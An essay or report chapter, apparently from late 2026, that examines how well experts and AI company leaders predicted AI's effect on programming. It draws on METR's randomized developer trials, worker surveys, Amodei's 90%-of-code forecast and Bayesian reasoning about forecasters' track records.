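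Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sold Copilot. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, calls their 55.8% result the most repeated productivity figure in the literature it covers, and notes that every later study of a broader group found a smaller effect. The test favoured Copilot because the program was small, self-contained and of a very common type. Anyone who used the result to forecast AI's effect on programming in general would probably have overestimated it.

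### METR's trial of 2025

METR's trial collected forecasts first and used real work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for accepting changes.

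Each developer listed jobs that the project needed, such as bugs to fix, and split up any that would take more than two hours. They predicted how long each job would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that job. On the 136 jobs where AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat window and agent, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. On the other 110, they had to work without generative AI. METR paid them $150 an hour. They reported their own times, which included making any changes that reviewers requested.

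Chance had given AI slightly harder jobs, which the developers expected to take 116 minutes without it, against 106 for the rest. A simple comparison of averages would therefore exaggerate any slowdown. Becker and colleagues corrected for this by fitting

$$\log T = \alpha + \beta\,A + \delta \log F + \varepsilon$$

Here T is the time a job took, F is the developer's forecast of the time it would take without AI, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. The proportional change in time due to AI is e^β − 1. Jobs took 34% longer with AI in the simple comparison and 19% longer in the corrected one.

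| | Change in time with AI | Speed compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 39% less | 1.64 times |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less | 1.61 times |
| Forecast by the developers | 24% less | 1.32 times |
| Measured result | 19% more | 0.84 times |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less | 1.25 times |

The 95% interval for the result runs from 2% to 39% more time. Even if the true figure were 2%, the developers' forecast would have been off by 26 percentage points. The result comes from 246 jobs done by only 16 people, so it is little evidence of how other developers would have fared.

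The experts knew the design of the study, the projects involved and how many of the developers had used AI tools. METR paid them for accuracy, and someone who forecast 38% less time would have earned about $20 of a possible $50. Half of the economists' forecasts were between 26% and 56% less time, though one economist expected 82% more time. None of the machine learning experts expected a slowdown. Two earlier trials on artificial tasks, including the one by Peng and colleagues, had found time reductions of 56% and 21%, and the experts may have chosen forecasts between those two results.

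The developers were wrong about the size of AI's effect but had some idea of where it would help. AI didn't slow them down on the jobs where they expected it to save the most time, and it slowed them down most where they expected the least help. Their forecasts of how long each job would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times.

*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts the developers' error with the underestimate in the Copilot trial. Participants' estimates afterwards were fairly similar, a 35% gain in the Copilot trial and a 20% saving in the other, but the measured effect was a speedup in the first and a slowdown in the second. The real effect of AI coding tools seems to depend much more on the particular job than people's impressions do.

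### Explanations and objections

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other nine, though they warned that the trial was too small to test each one properly.

Unreliable output was one of the five. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. On jobs with AI, they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. The size of the projects made this worse, as did unwritten knowledge that the models lacked, such as why an odd line of code had to stay. The developers also knew their projects so well that they needed little help.

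The fifth explanation was the developers' optimism about AI. Nobody had to use it, so developers could have stopped if they noticed it was wasting their time, but most did not notice. Some told METR that the work felt easier, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial, so they may have mistaken easier work for faster work.

In two experiments on simple mental tasks, people overestimated how much time AI would save them. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), a study of 1,237 people, participants predicted that AI would make them faster. AI made no difference to their times, but they reported less effort. They had predicted their unaided times accurately, and they didn't make the same mistake when they imagined help from another person. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people expected AI to save about 56 seconds per task, but it saved about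 8.

The evidence against other explanations for the slowdown is fairly good. The developers mostly used the best models then available. Those who worked in similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower with it. Screen recordings showed about the same slowdown as the developers' reported times, and they showed AI in use on only three of 54 tasks where METR had forbidden it.

A more serious objection is that the developers lacked practice with the tools. Rogelberg (2026), in *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time*, exaggerated by calling the tools "brand new" to them, since 93% had used tools like ChatGPT and 44% had used Cursor. Their results didn't improve over their first 50 hours with Cursor, or when Becker and colleagues left out each person's first eight tasks with AI. However, only one developer had more than 50 hours with Cursor, and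 that person worked faster with AI. A single case can't show whether long practice helps, especially since someone who relies on AI for months may also become slower without it.

The choice of projects more clearly limits how widely the result applies. AI slowed the developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best, and one developer who was new to a particular tool thought AI had saved three hours on it. Becker and colleagues therefore say that AI could well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that their trial doesn't show that AI slows down most programmers. The choice of projects does little to excuse the experts, though, because they had read a description of these projects and were forecasting results for them.

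### A follow-up that developers avoided

METR began a second trial in August 2025, by which time many developers had started using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) described the results in February. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones had completed more than 800 jobs in 143 projects, some of them smaller and newer than those in the first trial. Negative figures mean that AI reduced the time taken:

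| Group | Estimated change in time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither group's result rules out AI having no effect. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but it calls the data unreliable and the evidence for the size of the change very weak.

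The trial had trouble because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have to do about half of their tasks, chosen at random, without it. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had not submitted some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks on which AI was not allowed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI.

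Suppose a developer has ten jobs that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts the time by 5% on half of them and by 60% on the other half. The average saving is 32.5%, but if the developer submits only the five jobs with the 5% saving, the trial will measure 5%. Randomly assigning jobs to be done with or without AI can't correct this, because the developer has already left out the other five. METR therefore believes its estimates are probably too low.

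Agents also made it harder for developers to say how long they had spent on each job, because they often did something else while an agent worked, and some ran several agents at once.

### What workers say about their own gains

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

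Speed and value differ partly because AI changes what people choose to do. With AI, a researcher might spend an hour building an interactive data display that nobody would have spent a day on before. METR (2026) gives the example of someone who spends four hours a day coding with AI, four times as fast as without it, and four hours in meetings. Reproducing that day's work without AI would take 20 hours (4 × 4 + 4), an uplift of 2.5 on the work the person does now. If the person used to split an eight-hour day equally between coding and meetings, AI would cut that day's work to five hours, an uplift of only 1.6 on the work they did before.

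That example comes from a study of 5,305 work sessions in which seven METR employees used Claude Code in January 2026. METR had a language model estimate how long each piece of work would have taken without AI. These estimates were about 1.5 to 13 times the time actually spent, depending on the employee. The employee with the highest ratio typically ran more than two agents at once. METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit, because the sessions leave out work done without AI and include jobs that nobody would otherwise have done.

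Survey respondents also forecast that in March 2027 their work would be worth 2.5 times what it would be without AI. They estimated the same ratio at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026. The 2025 estimate is close to what developers in METR's first trial believed, but not to what METR measured. If METR repeats the survey in 2027, the forecast can be compared with what people report then, but both numbers could be too high.

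METR found reasons to suspect that respondents had overstated their gains. It closely examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. In the two cases where it could inspect public results, it was confident that the person had exaggerated. Its own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported lower gains than any other group. The sample was also far from representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

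At the time of the survey, METR knew of only one study, its own trial from early 2025, that had compared people's reports with experimental results for the same people and the same measure.

### Why useful abilities can have small effects

Forecasters in the tournaments mostly expected too little progress on AI benchmarks, but the experts in METR's trial expected AI to help far more than it did. Both findings could be right, because a benchmark problem ends when the code passes its tests, whereas in a real project someone must also decide whether the change is good enough to keep. METR's *Notes* report a March 2026 study in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Becker and colleagues had similar preliminary results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which often got the main part of a job right but left out tests or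 documentation.

The extra checking can slow down a whole company. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Programmers produced more code, but the firms' software output didn't rise to match. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and reviewers sent back more changes for revision. The study was not randomized, so other differences between the firms could have affected the results.

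A forecast of an effect also has to specify how the effect will be measured. In METR's first trial, developers took longer to finish jobs with AI and wrote 47% more code relative to the expected length of the job, although the difference in code was not statistically significant. Counting lines of code would therefore have suggested that AI made them more productive. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found that studies of AI coding assistants used 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes, and that a typical study used five.

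People may also not use a tool they are given. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) cites a large trial in which only 44% of the developers given an AI coding tool at one company adopted it within 29 weeks. If a tool saves 44% of developers 20% of their time and the rest save nothing, the average saving is about 9%. A forecast that is right about the saving for users could therefore still overestimate the company's average saving.

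The same error has occurred outside programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares forecasts with the results of a trial in which novices tried to carry out biology experiments with or without language models. The median forecaster expected 27% of the people with AI and 12% of those without it to complete three core laboratory tasks, but only 5% and 7% did. Superforecasters were more accurate than the biologists, although they had done worse than AI experts on benchmark questions. Their caution about AI may explain both results.

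### How quickly a result ages

The developers in METR's first trial completed most of their tasks in February and March 2025. Becker and colleagues published the result that July and warned that better models might soon speed up the same developers on the same projects. Fortune reran its story about the slowdown on 5 January 2026, six weeks after Anthropic released Opus 4.5. By then the measurements were almost a year old, and METR's follow-up was already producing different results.

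The trial remains good evidence about forecasts made in early 2025, and AI Futures Project reasonably used it to lower its estimate of uplift for that period. It is much weaker evidence about 2026. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR used the amount of code Anthropic reported merging to argue that coding agents alone probably made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. His estimate comes from an economic model, not an experiment, but even a much smaller gain would be very different from the 19% slowdown in the trial.

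GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running biology trials about every six months, because long ones also can't keep up with the release of new models. Frequent trials of programmers would be harder to run if more and more programmers refuse to work without AI.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a later pilot in which everyone had AI and worked on the same task, making a program for further training a language model run faster. METR randomly assigned each person either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and each had eight hours of their own time to spend. People using Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone worked on the same task, nobody could withhold the tasks on which AI would help most. However, the pilot measures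 only the difference between two models, and Fable 5 may have been unusually good at this one task. Forecasters could use repeated trials of this kind to predict how much the next model will help, but they would still need another way to estimate how much people gain from having AI at all.

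## Public predictions compared with actual use

Most people who know of a prediction about AI and programming heard it from the head of an AI company, at an event or on a podcast. These predictions rarely include a probability or rules for deciding the outcome. Whether a prediction is judged correct can therefore depend on a single word, which newspapers sometimes omit when they repeat the claim.

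### Ninety percent of the code

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known of these predictions on 10 March 2025. He thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He expected programmers to keep deciding what an app should do and whether its design was secure (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

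Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. He introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which suggests Anthropic's own, but he was answering a question about jobs, so listeners could naturally take him to mean everyone's. Three days later Fortune (2025) wrote "all the code produced", and its photo caption changed his "may" for March 2026 to "will". The Information revisited the forecast in September, after the six months had passed, and also treated it as covering all code.

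That month, Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. He later told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the company's code, Amodei replied that it was true of many teams but not uniformly.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, collected these remarks and also talked privately with Anthropic employees. His assessment, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, gives different answers for different meanings of "code". Merged lines are those that programmers accept into a shared program:

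| What counts as "the code" | AI's share in autumn 2025 | Verdict on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All code, at every company | far below 90% | wrong |
| Lines merged at Anthropic | about 50% | wrong |
| Lines merged on a minority of Anthropic's teams | about 90% | right |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run only once | probably closer to 90% than 50% | arguable |

The verdict in the first row is the easiest to defend. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) put the share at 20 to 40% in most businesses other than Anthropic. Greenblatt thought the second row was closest to what people usually mean by the code a software engineer writes, and on that reading Amodei was wrong even about Anthropic.

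Greenblatt also estimated how wrong Amodei's prediction was. Its range of three to six months suggests a median of about four and a half months, and perhaps a 65% chance of success within six. That gives Amodei a Brier score of 0.65², or 0.42. Greenblatt believed that a forecast of his own would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit, meaning it would have given slightly more than twice the probability to what happened. Amodei's implied chance of failure was 35%, so Greenblatt's would have been just over 70%. But Greenblatt had not published such a forecast beforehand.

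Later figures show roughly when the forecast came true at Anthropic. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of merged code before February 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. The IPO prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 states that Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September, according to Montoro (2026) in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*. If "contributions" means merged code, Claude probably passed 90% between 14 and 18 months after Amodei spoke. Greenblatt had guessed 9 to 15 months, so he was probably a little early too.

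The filing doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. It also states that the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of that, people wrote the other tenth, which is 4.5 times as much as in 2024, when they wrote nearly all of it themselves. That is hard to believe. If people wrote as much as before and AI accounted for all the growth, AI's share would be

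$$s = 1 - \frac{1}{G}$$

where G is the growth in total code. For G = 45, this is about 98%. Claude's share of the lines was therefore probably well above 90%, unless the two figures count different things.

By the same formula, a 90% share is weak evidence of labour saved, because total code could grow tenfold while people write as much by hand as before. Greenblatt expected that even a true 90% would less than double engineers' productivity, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. A reader of his post thought a gain of at least fourfold was more likely. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in code per engineer for the second quarter of 2026, but called it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity.

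### Altman, Zuckerberg and Garman

On 6 January 2025, Altman wrote on his blog that during the year "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and "materially change" what companies produced. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a public record, marks this as missed, along with Amodei's 90%. But "may" is compatible with almost any probability. If Altman had given the prediction a 30% chance, its failure would be only weak evidence of poor forecasting.

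The forecast was also partly right. Coding agents became ordinary products in 2025, and programmers used them for real work. The larger claim about companies' output has much less support, because firms that adopted coding tools didn't increase their software output as much as the amount of code they produced.

Outside programming, agents did poorly. In *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, Cal Newport, who writes about technology and work, recalls that OpenAI's product chief had promised help with paperwork and hotel bookings. Newport describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes trying to choose an item from a drop-down menu on a property website. He suggests that the industry expected skill at programming to carry over to other work, which seemed natural at the time.

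Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, was more definite than Altman. In an interview that January, quoted by Fortune (2025), he said he expected Meta and its rivals to have AI "probably in 2025" that "can effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer". Fortune (2025) reported that he made a similar claim around the time of Meta's results later that month.

Zuckerberg's forecast appears to have failed for Meta itself. A year later, Goldman (2026) described the company as trying to catch up after its models had fallen behind those of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, while Zuckerberg promised a "major AI acceleration" in 2026. The forecast was more accurate for Meta's rivals. By December 2025, the best model had a time horizon of almost five hours, but a mid-level engineer often has to complete work that takes weeks.

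At a Meta conference in 2025, Zuckerberg also predicted how much of the company's code AI would write, as Cecily Mauran reports in *Mark Zuckerberg wants AI to do half of Meta's coding by 2026*. At the same event, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said AI had written "maybe 20 to 30 percent" of the code in his company's repositories. A chief executive can help make this kind of forecast come true. According to People Matters, managers in one large Meta division expected 65% of engineers to write more than three-quarters of their code with AI tools in the first half of 2026. If Meta reaches such targets, it will be partly because staff were told to reach them. Writing code "with AI tools" is also a looser standard than having AI write it.

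Windows Central quoted Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services, as saying in 2024 that "24 months from now, or some amount of time", it was "possible that most developers are not coding". This forecast is hard to prove wrong because it claims only a possibility and sets no firm date. If 24 months was the deadline, it fell in 2026. By then, engineers at Anthropic mostly directed and reviewed Claude's work, so the description was close to true there.

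Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. This is roughly what Garman had in mind, but the data covers only people who had chosen to use a coding agent, so it can't show what most developers do.

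### The sceptics' turn

Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI, said on a podcast in October 2025 that the industry had been making "overpredictions". He thought people should talk about a decade of agents instead of a year of them. Rob Wiblin recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that Karpathy also called agents "slop". Two months later, after trying newer coding agents, Karpathy wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer" and compared their effect on the profession to a magnitude-9 earthquake.

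Wiblin, who presents the 80,000 Hours podcast, attributes most of the change to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November. He says models had become just reliable enough at each step that delegating a well-specified task was finally quicker than doing it oneself. Small gains in reliability per step can have this effect on long tasks, but the change surprised Wiblin too. He had just prepared a video explaining why experts expected human-level AI later than they had before, and he now thinks it may be "the worst-timed thing" he has published.

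Karpathy's change of mind seems to have been narrower than the complete reversal Wiblin describes. His December remarks were about programming and gave no new date for anything else. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* records his ten-year estimate as a forecast for artificial general intelligence. Karpathy badly misjudged how soon coding agents would impress him, but it is too early to tell whether the ten-year estimate was also wrong.

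In his January 2026 article, Newport mostly assessed the previous year, and his assessment was reasonable for jobs other than programming. He granted that coding agents had become very capable, but wrote that nobody knew how to build the promised digital employees, and resolved to respond only to what AI could already do. This was risky advice when AI's abilities were changing so quickly. According to Wiblin, Anthropic's new product Cowork brought agents to millions of people over the following months.

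Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, has been more willing to make testable predictions. He has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy employee, about whether AI will manage at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. In 2025 he also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year, and said he wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved. Taylor judged this prediction correct because AI could perhaps do only one of the tasks, which involved reading comprehension.

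The programming task in the bet is to reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or from conversations with someone who isn't an expert. Sumner's port of Bun was more than fifty times that length, but it wouldn't count because it was a supervised translation with 19 known bugs. Few human teams could promise 10,000 lines without a bug either, so Marcus may win this part of the bet even if AI comes to write most of the world's software.

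Marcus also told Newport that language models would never be able to deliver what companies had promised for agents. Unlike the bet, this prediction has no deadline or list of tasks, so it could be proven wrong but never confirmed.

Taylor graded 12 predictions about 2025, by people ranging from Elon Musk to anonymous posters. Ten were wrong or mostly wrong, and nine of those overestimated AI. The exception was Taylor's own prediction about a word puzzle, which reasoning models turned out to be able to solve. Taylor points out that people who expect little change in the next year rarely make striking predictions, so the collection contains too few of their predictions.

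### Anthropic's date for "powerful AI"

In March 2025 Anthropic told the United States government that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Such systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields and work on their own for days or weeks. Amodei wrote in an essay that there could be millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

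Greenblatt proposed a test for this prediction in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in autumn 2025. AI would have to be able to take over practically all AI research and development, along with most other work that people can do remotely. The prediction would fail if AI clearly could do none of this by July 2027. He assumed Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%, and his own estimate was 6%.

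Amodei seemed less sure of the date than his company. At the Council on Foreign Relations that month, he said he was 70 or 80% confident that such systems would arrive in "two years, three years, maybe four". That range starts in March 2027, when Anthropic's official range ends.

Greenblatt also worked backwards from March 2027 to what people should see during 2026 if Anthropic was right. Engineers' speed here means how fast research engineers at an AI company work compared with working without AI:

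| Month in 2026 | Engineers' speed | Tasks that AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March | 1.8 times | one day of an engineer's work |
| June | almost 3 times | two weeks |
| September | about 5 times | many months |
| December | (AI does nearly all research engineering) | nearly all |

Progress in March was close to this schedule. Researchers at Anthropic estimated that they produced about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without AI, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Greenblatt suggested halving METR's figures because real work inside a company is harder, which gives six hours, nearly a working day.

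By June, Greenblatt's schedule required a horizon of about 80 hours. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, or eight after halving. In September, Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reported the company's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. The schedule would require that share to approach 100% by February.

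Greenblatt himself underestimated near-term progress. Extending METR's trend, he had expected horizons of 16 hours at 50% reliability and three hours at 80% by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview reached both in the spring. He may still be right about powerful AI. If it doesn't arrive in time, his 6% forecast will have a Brier score of less than 0.01, and Anthropic's supposed 50% will have a score of 0.25. If it does arrive, his score will be 0.88.

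Amodei's date for powerful AI, which he called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", had not quite passed in early December 2026. AI had met parts of his description, such as settling open questions in mathematics. On 3 November, Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that drastically faster AI progress was close. That is a weaker claim than saying powerful AI had arrived.

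OpenAI set itself a more modest target, an AI research intern by September 2026. An intern usually works on a question someone else has chosen, and AI could already do some work of that kind. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored the results from 0%, the weak model's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

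A harder test would be to ask an AI to invent a training method that works as well as a recent human-designed one it has not seen. Few interns could do this, so a failure would be evidence against Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI but little evidence that OpenAI had missed its target.

### How much people used AI in 2026

Predictions about the workforce also depend on what happens at companies that don't build AI. According to Fortune, AI wrote 20 to 40% of the code at most of them in January 2026, up from almost nothing three years earlier. That was still far below 90%. If people went on writing as much code by hand, a company at 40% would have to produce six times as much code in total to reach 90%, and a company at 20% eight times as much. Anthropic's code per engineer did grow that much, but Montoro reports that the company's filing describes it as one of the heaviest users of its own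 technology.

The price of computing is an indirect measure of use. Wiblin reports that the rental price of the H100, an AI chip from 2022, rose by 50% between December 2025 and early July 2026, although better chips were available and computing usually gets cheaper. He thinks this is probably because AI was becoming useful faster than manufacturers could supply chips. The increase suggests heavy use, but it doesn't show who the users were or whether their companies produced more, which was the larger part of Altman's claim.

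Some Claude Code users were not programmers. In the sessions Anthropic analysed, people in every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks nearly as often as software engineers. People who knew more about the subject of their task succeeded more often. Success meant achieving what the person had set out to do, with evidence such as passing tests, so a short script for personal use could count as much as a repair to a large program.

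At Anthropic, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the results, so they are weaker evidence than scores on a test with fixed answers. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude was still much worse than people at choosing which goals to pursue.

Agents did less well at running a business. Wiblin describes experiments in which AI managed simulated vending machines or ran a real café and a real shop, where it dealt with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He concludes that AI still struggles with such work, and counts the gap between its performance on tidy and messy tasks among the four biggest open questions in forecasting human-level AI.

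### What insiders know and what they sell

Amodei, Altman and Zuckerberg all run companies that gain when investors and customers expect rapid progress. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to go public when it published its figures on Claude's share of the code. However, Anthropic was also calling for an industry-wide pause in AI development at the time. Greenblatt thought Amodei had an incentive to imply that progress was fast and that his prediction had come true. He was less troubled by the forecast than by the failure to admit plainly that it was wrong.

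Interests of this kind affect casual remarks more than formal documents. In January 2026, Boris Cherny of Anthropic wrote that AI produced "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's own figure for May was "more than 80%". A company can face legal action over false statements in a prospectus, so the figure of 90% for September deserves more trust than remarks made on a stage, even without a definition of "contribution". Sceptics such as Marcus and Newport also have an interest, because they write for readers who value their doubts, but this incentive is much smaller than that of a share offering.

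Insiders see models before the public does, which gives them a real advantage in predicting the next few months. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 about seven months before its release, and Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview before outsiders could. Amodei also told the Council on Foreign Relations that in about 2019 he and his colleagues had predicted that within five years models would bring in billions of dollars and help people write code. That was an excellent forecast, though his later recollection is weaker evidence than a dated document would be.

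Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher, made one of the most accurate predictions in Taylor's collection. In 2025 he expected models to work on their own for full eight-hour days by mid-2026, and by METR's measure Opus 4.6 passed that level in February 2026. Anyone could have made this prediction without inside knowledge, because GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes in August 2025, and a horizon that doubled every four months would reach eight hours the following spring.

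As an insider, Amodei should have been well placed to make his 90% prediction. It covered only the next six months, and he could have looked up the current share at Anthropic, which had been in the low single digits just before he spoke. Seeing the next model early would have helped him judge what it could do, but not how quickly hundreds of engineers would change the way they worked. Outsiders also found such changes hard to predict. For example, forecasters greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue.

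In January 2026 Amodei made another short-range forecast, saying the industry might be six to twelve months from AI doing most or all of software engineers' work. The twelve months end in January 2027. Whether the forecast was accurate will again depend on which engineers he meant and whether directing and reviewing an agent counts as part of their work.

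## What a forecaster's record can and cannot prove

Schrittwieser correctly predicted when agents would manage eight hours of work, while Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code was wrong on most readings. It seems reasonable to trust Schrittwieser more next time, but how much more depends on how often an ordinary forecaster would have done as well and on why people noticed his forecast.

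Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular forecaster is unusually skilled. The forecaster then makes a difficult prediction that comes true. A skilled person would be right half the time and an ordinary one 10% of the time, so success is five times as likely with skill. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the forecaster is skilled is now

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.05}{0.14} \approx 36\%$$

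A single success more than triples the probability that a forecaster is skilled, but luck is still the more likely explanation because ordinary forecasters are so much more common. A second success of the same kind, on an unrelated question, would raise that probability to about 74%.

### Forecasters who become known for being right

This calculation assumes that someone chose the forecaster beforehand. More often, people look for a successful forecaster after the event. If a hundred ordinary people each made a different prediction with a 10% chance of success, about ten would be right, and the chance that at least one would be right is over 99.99%. Finding a successful forecaster in a large crowd is therefore almost no evidence that anyone in it is skilled.

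The 36% can still hold when a forecaster is chosen after succeeding. If ten of the hundred are skilled, about five of them will succeed, along with nine of the other 90, and five out of 14 is 36%. But someone who chose a forecaster in advance may have had a good reason to start with a 10% chance of skill, such as knowing the person's methods. If the success is the only reason anyone noticed the forecaster, the right starting point is the share of skilled people in the crowd, which may be much lower.

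The success is also weaker evidence if each person made ten such predictions and the public heard only about the ones that came true. An ordinary forecaster then has a 65% chance of at least one success, and a skilled one is almost certain to have one.

| Case | Chance of skill beforehand | How many times likelier success is with skill | Chance of skill afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen in advance, one prediction | 10% | 5 | 36% |
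| Picked out of a hundred, one of them skilled | 1% | 5 | 5% |
| Chosen in advance, best of ten predictions | 10% | 1.5 | 15% |
| Picked out of a hundred, best of ten predictions | 1% | 1.5 | 1.5% |

Correctly predicting an extreme event can even be a sign that a forecaster is less accurate overall. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, the business professors Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang reached this conclusion from a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and forecasts published in the Wall Street Journal. Fang, quoted by NYU Stern, explained that people who make bold predictions tend to overestimate how likely extreme events are. They are occasionally right about an extreme event but do worse overall. In an interview reproduced by Marotta On Money, one of the researchers said that the analyst with the most accurate extreme forecasts had the worst overall record by far.

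Those analysts were forecasting inflation and interest rates. AI benchmark scores have several times risen faster than most forecasters expected, so habitually predicting extreme results has probably hurt people's accuracy less there. Even so, the study is a good reason to check a forecaster's unremarkable predictions as well as the famous one.

The dates people hear for human-level AI also depend on who chooses to speak. AI Impacts (2015) compared public statements with surveys of roughly similar groups and found that the statements tended to give dates roughly a decade earlier. The comparison is rough, and about half of the surveys gave dates close to those in the statements. But the gap fits the idea that people with surprising views are more likely to publicize them.

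### Many questions with one cause

On each of the four resolved AI questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the experts gave the actual outcome between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, we could multiply these ratios to get about 65 to 1. Someone who started out undecided between the two groups' views of AI progress would then be 98% confident in the experts' view.

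However, all four outcomes depended heavily on how fast language models improved. If they amount to one question, the ratio is only between about 2 and 4, and the same person should be 68 to 79% confident. That still favors the experts, but much less strongly.

Most sets of questions fall between these extremes. If every pair of results has correlation r, then n questions contain about as much information as

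$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 20 questions are worth 1.9 independent ones, and 40 are worth 1.95. A long list of correct predictions about AI benchmarks may therefore be little better evidence than a short one.

When questions are correlated, gambling can also put a forecaster at the top of a ranking. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of political questions that mostly depend on who wins an election. Suppose there are 20 such questions, the election is a toss-up, and its result settles all of them. An honest forecaster answers 50% each time and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who treats one candidate's victory as certain is equally likely to score 0, which is perfect, or 1. That is worse on average, but if two gamblers back different candidates, one of them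 is sure to finish first.

The winner of a forecasting contest about 2022 admitted to choosing answers that maximized the chance of winning rather than the chance that each answer was correct. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with a new starting date, because someone who gambles this way is unlikely to be lucky every time.

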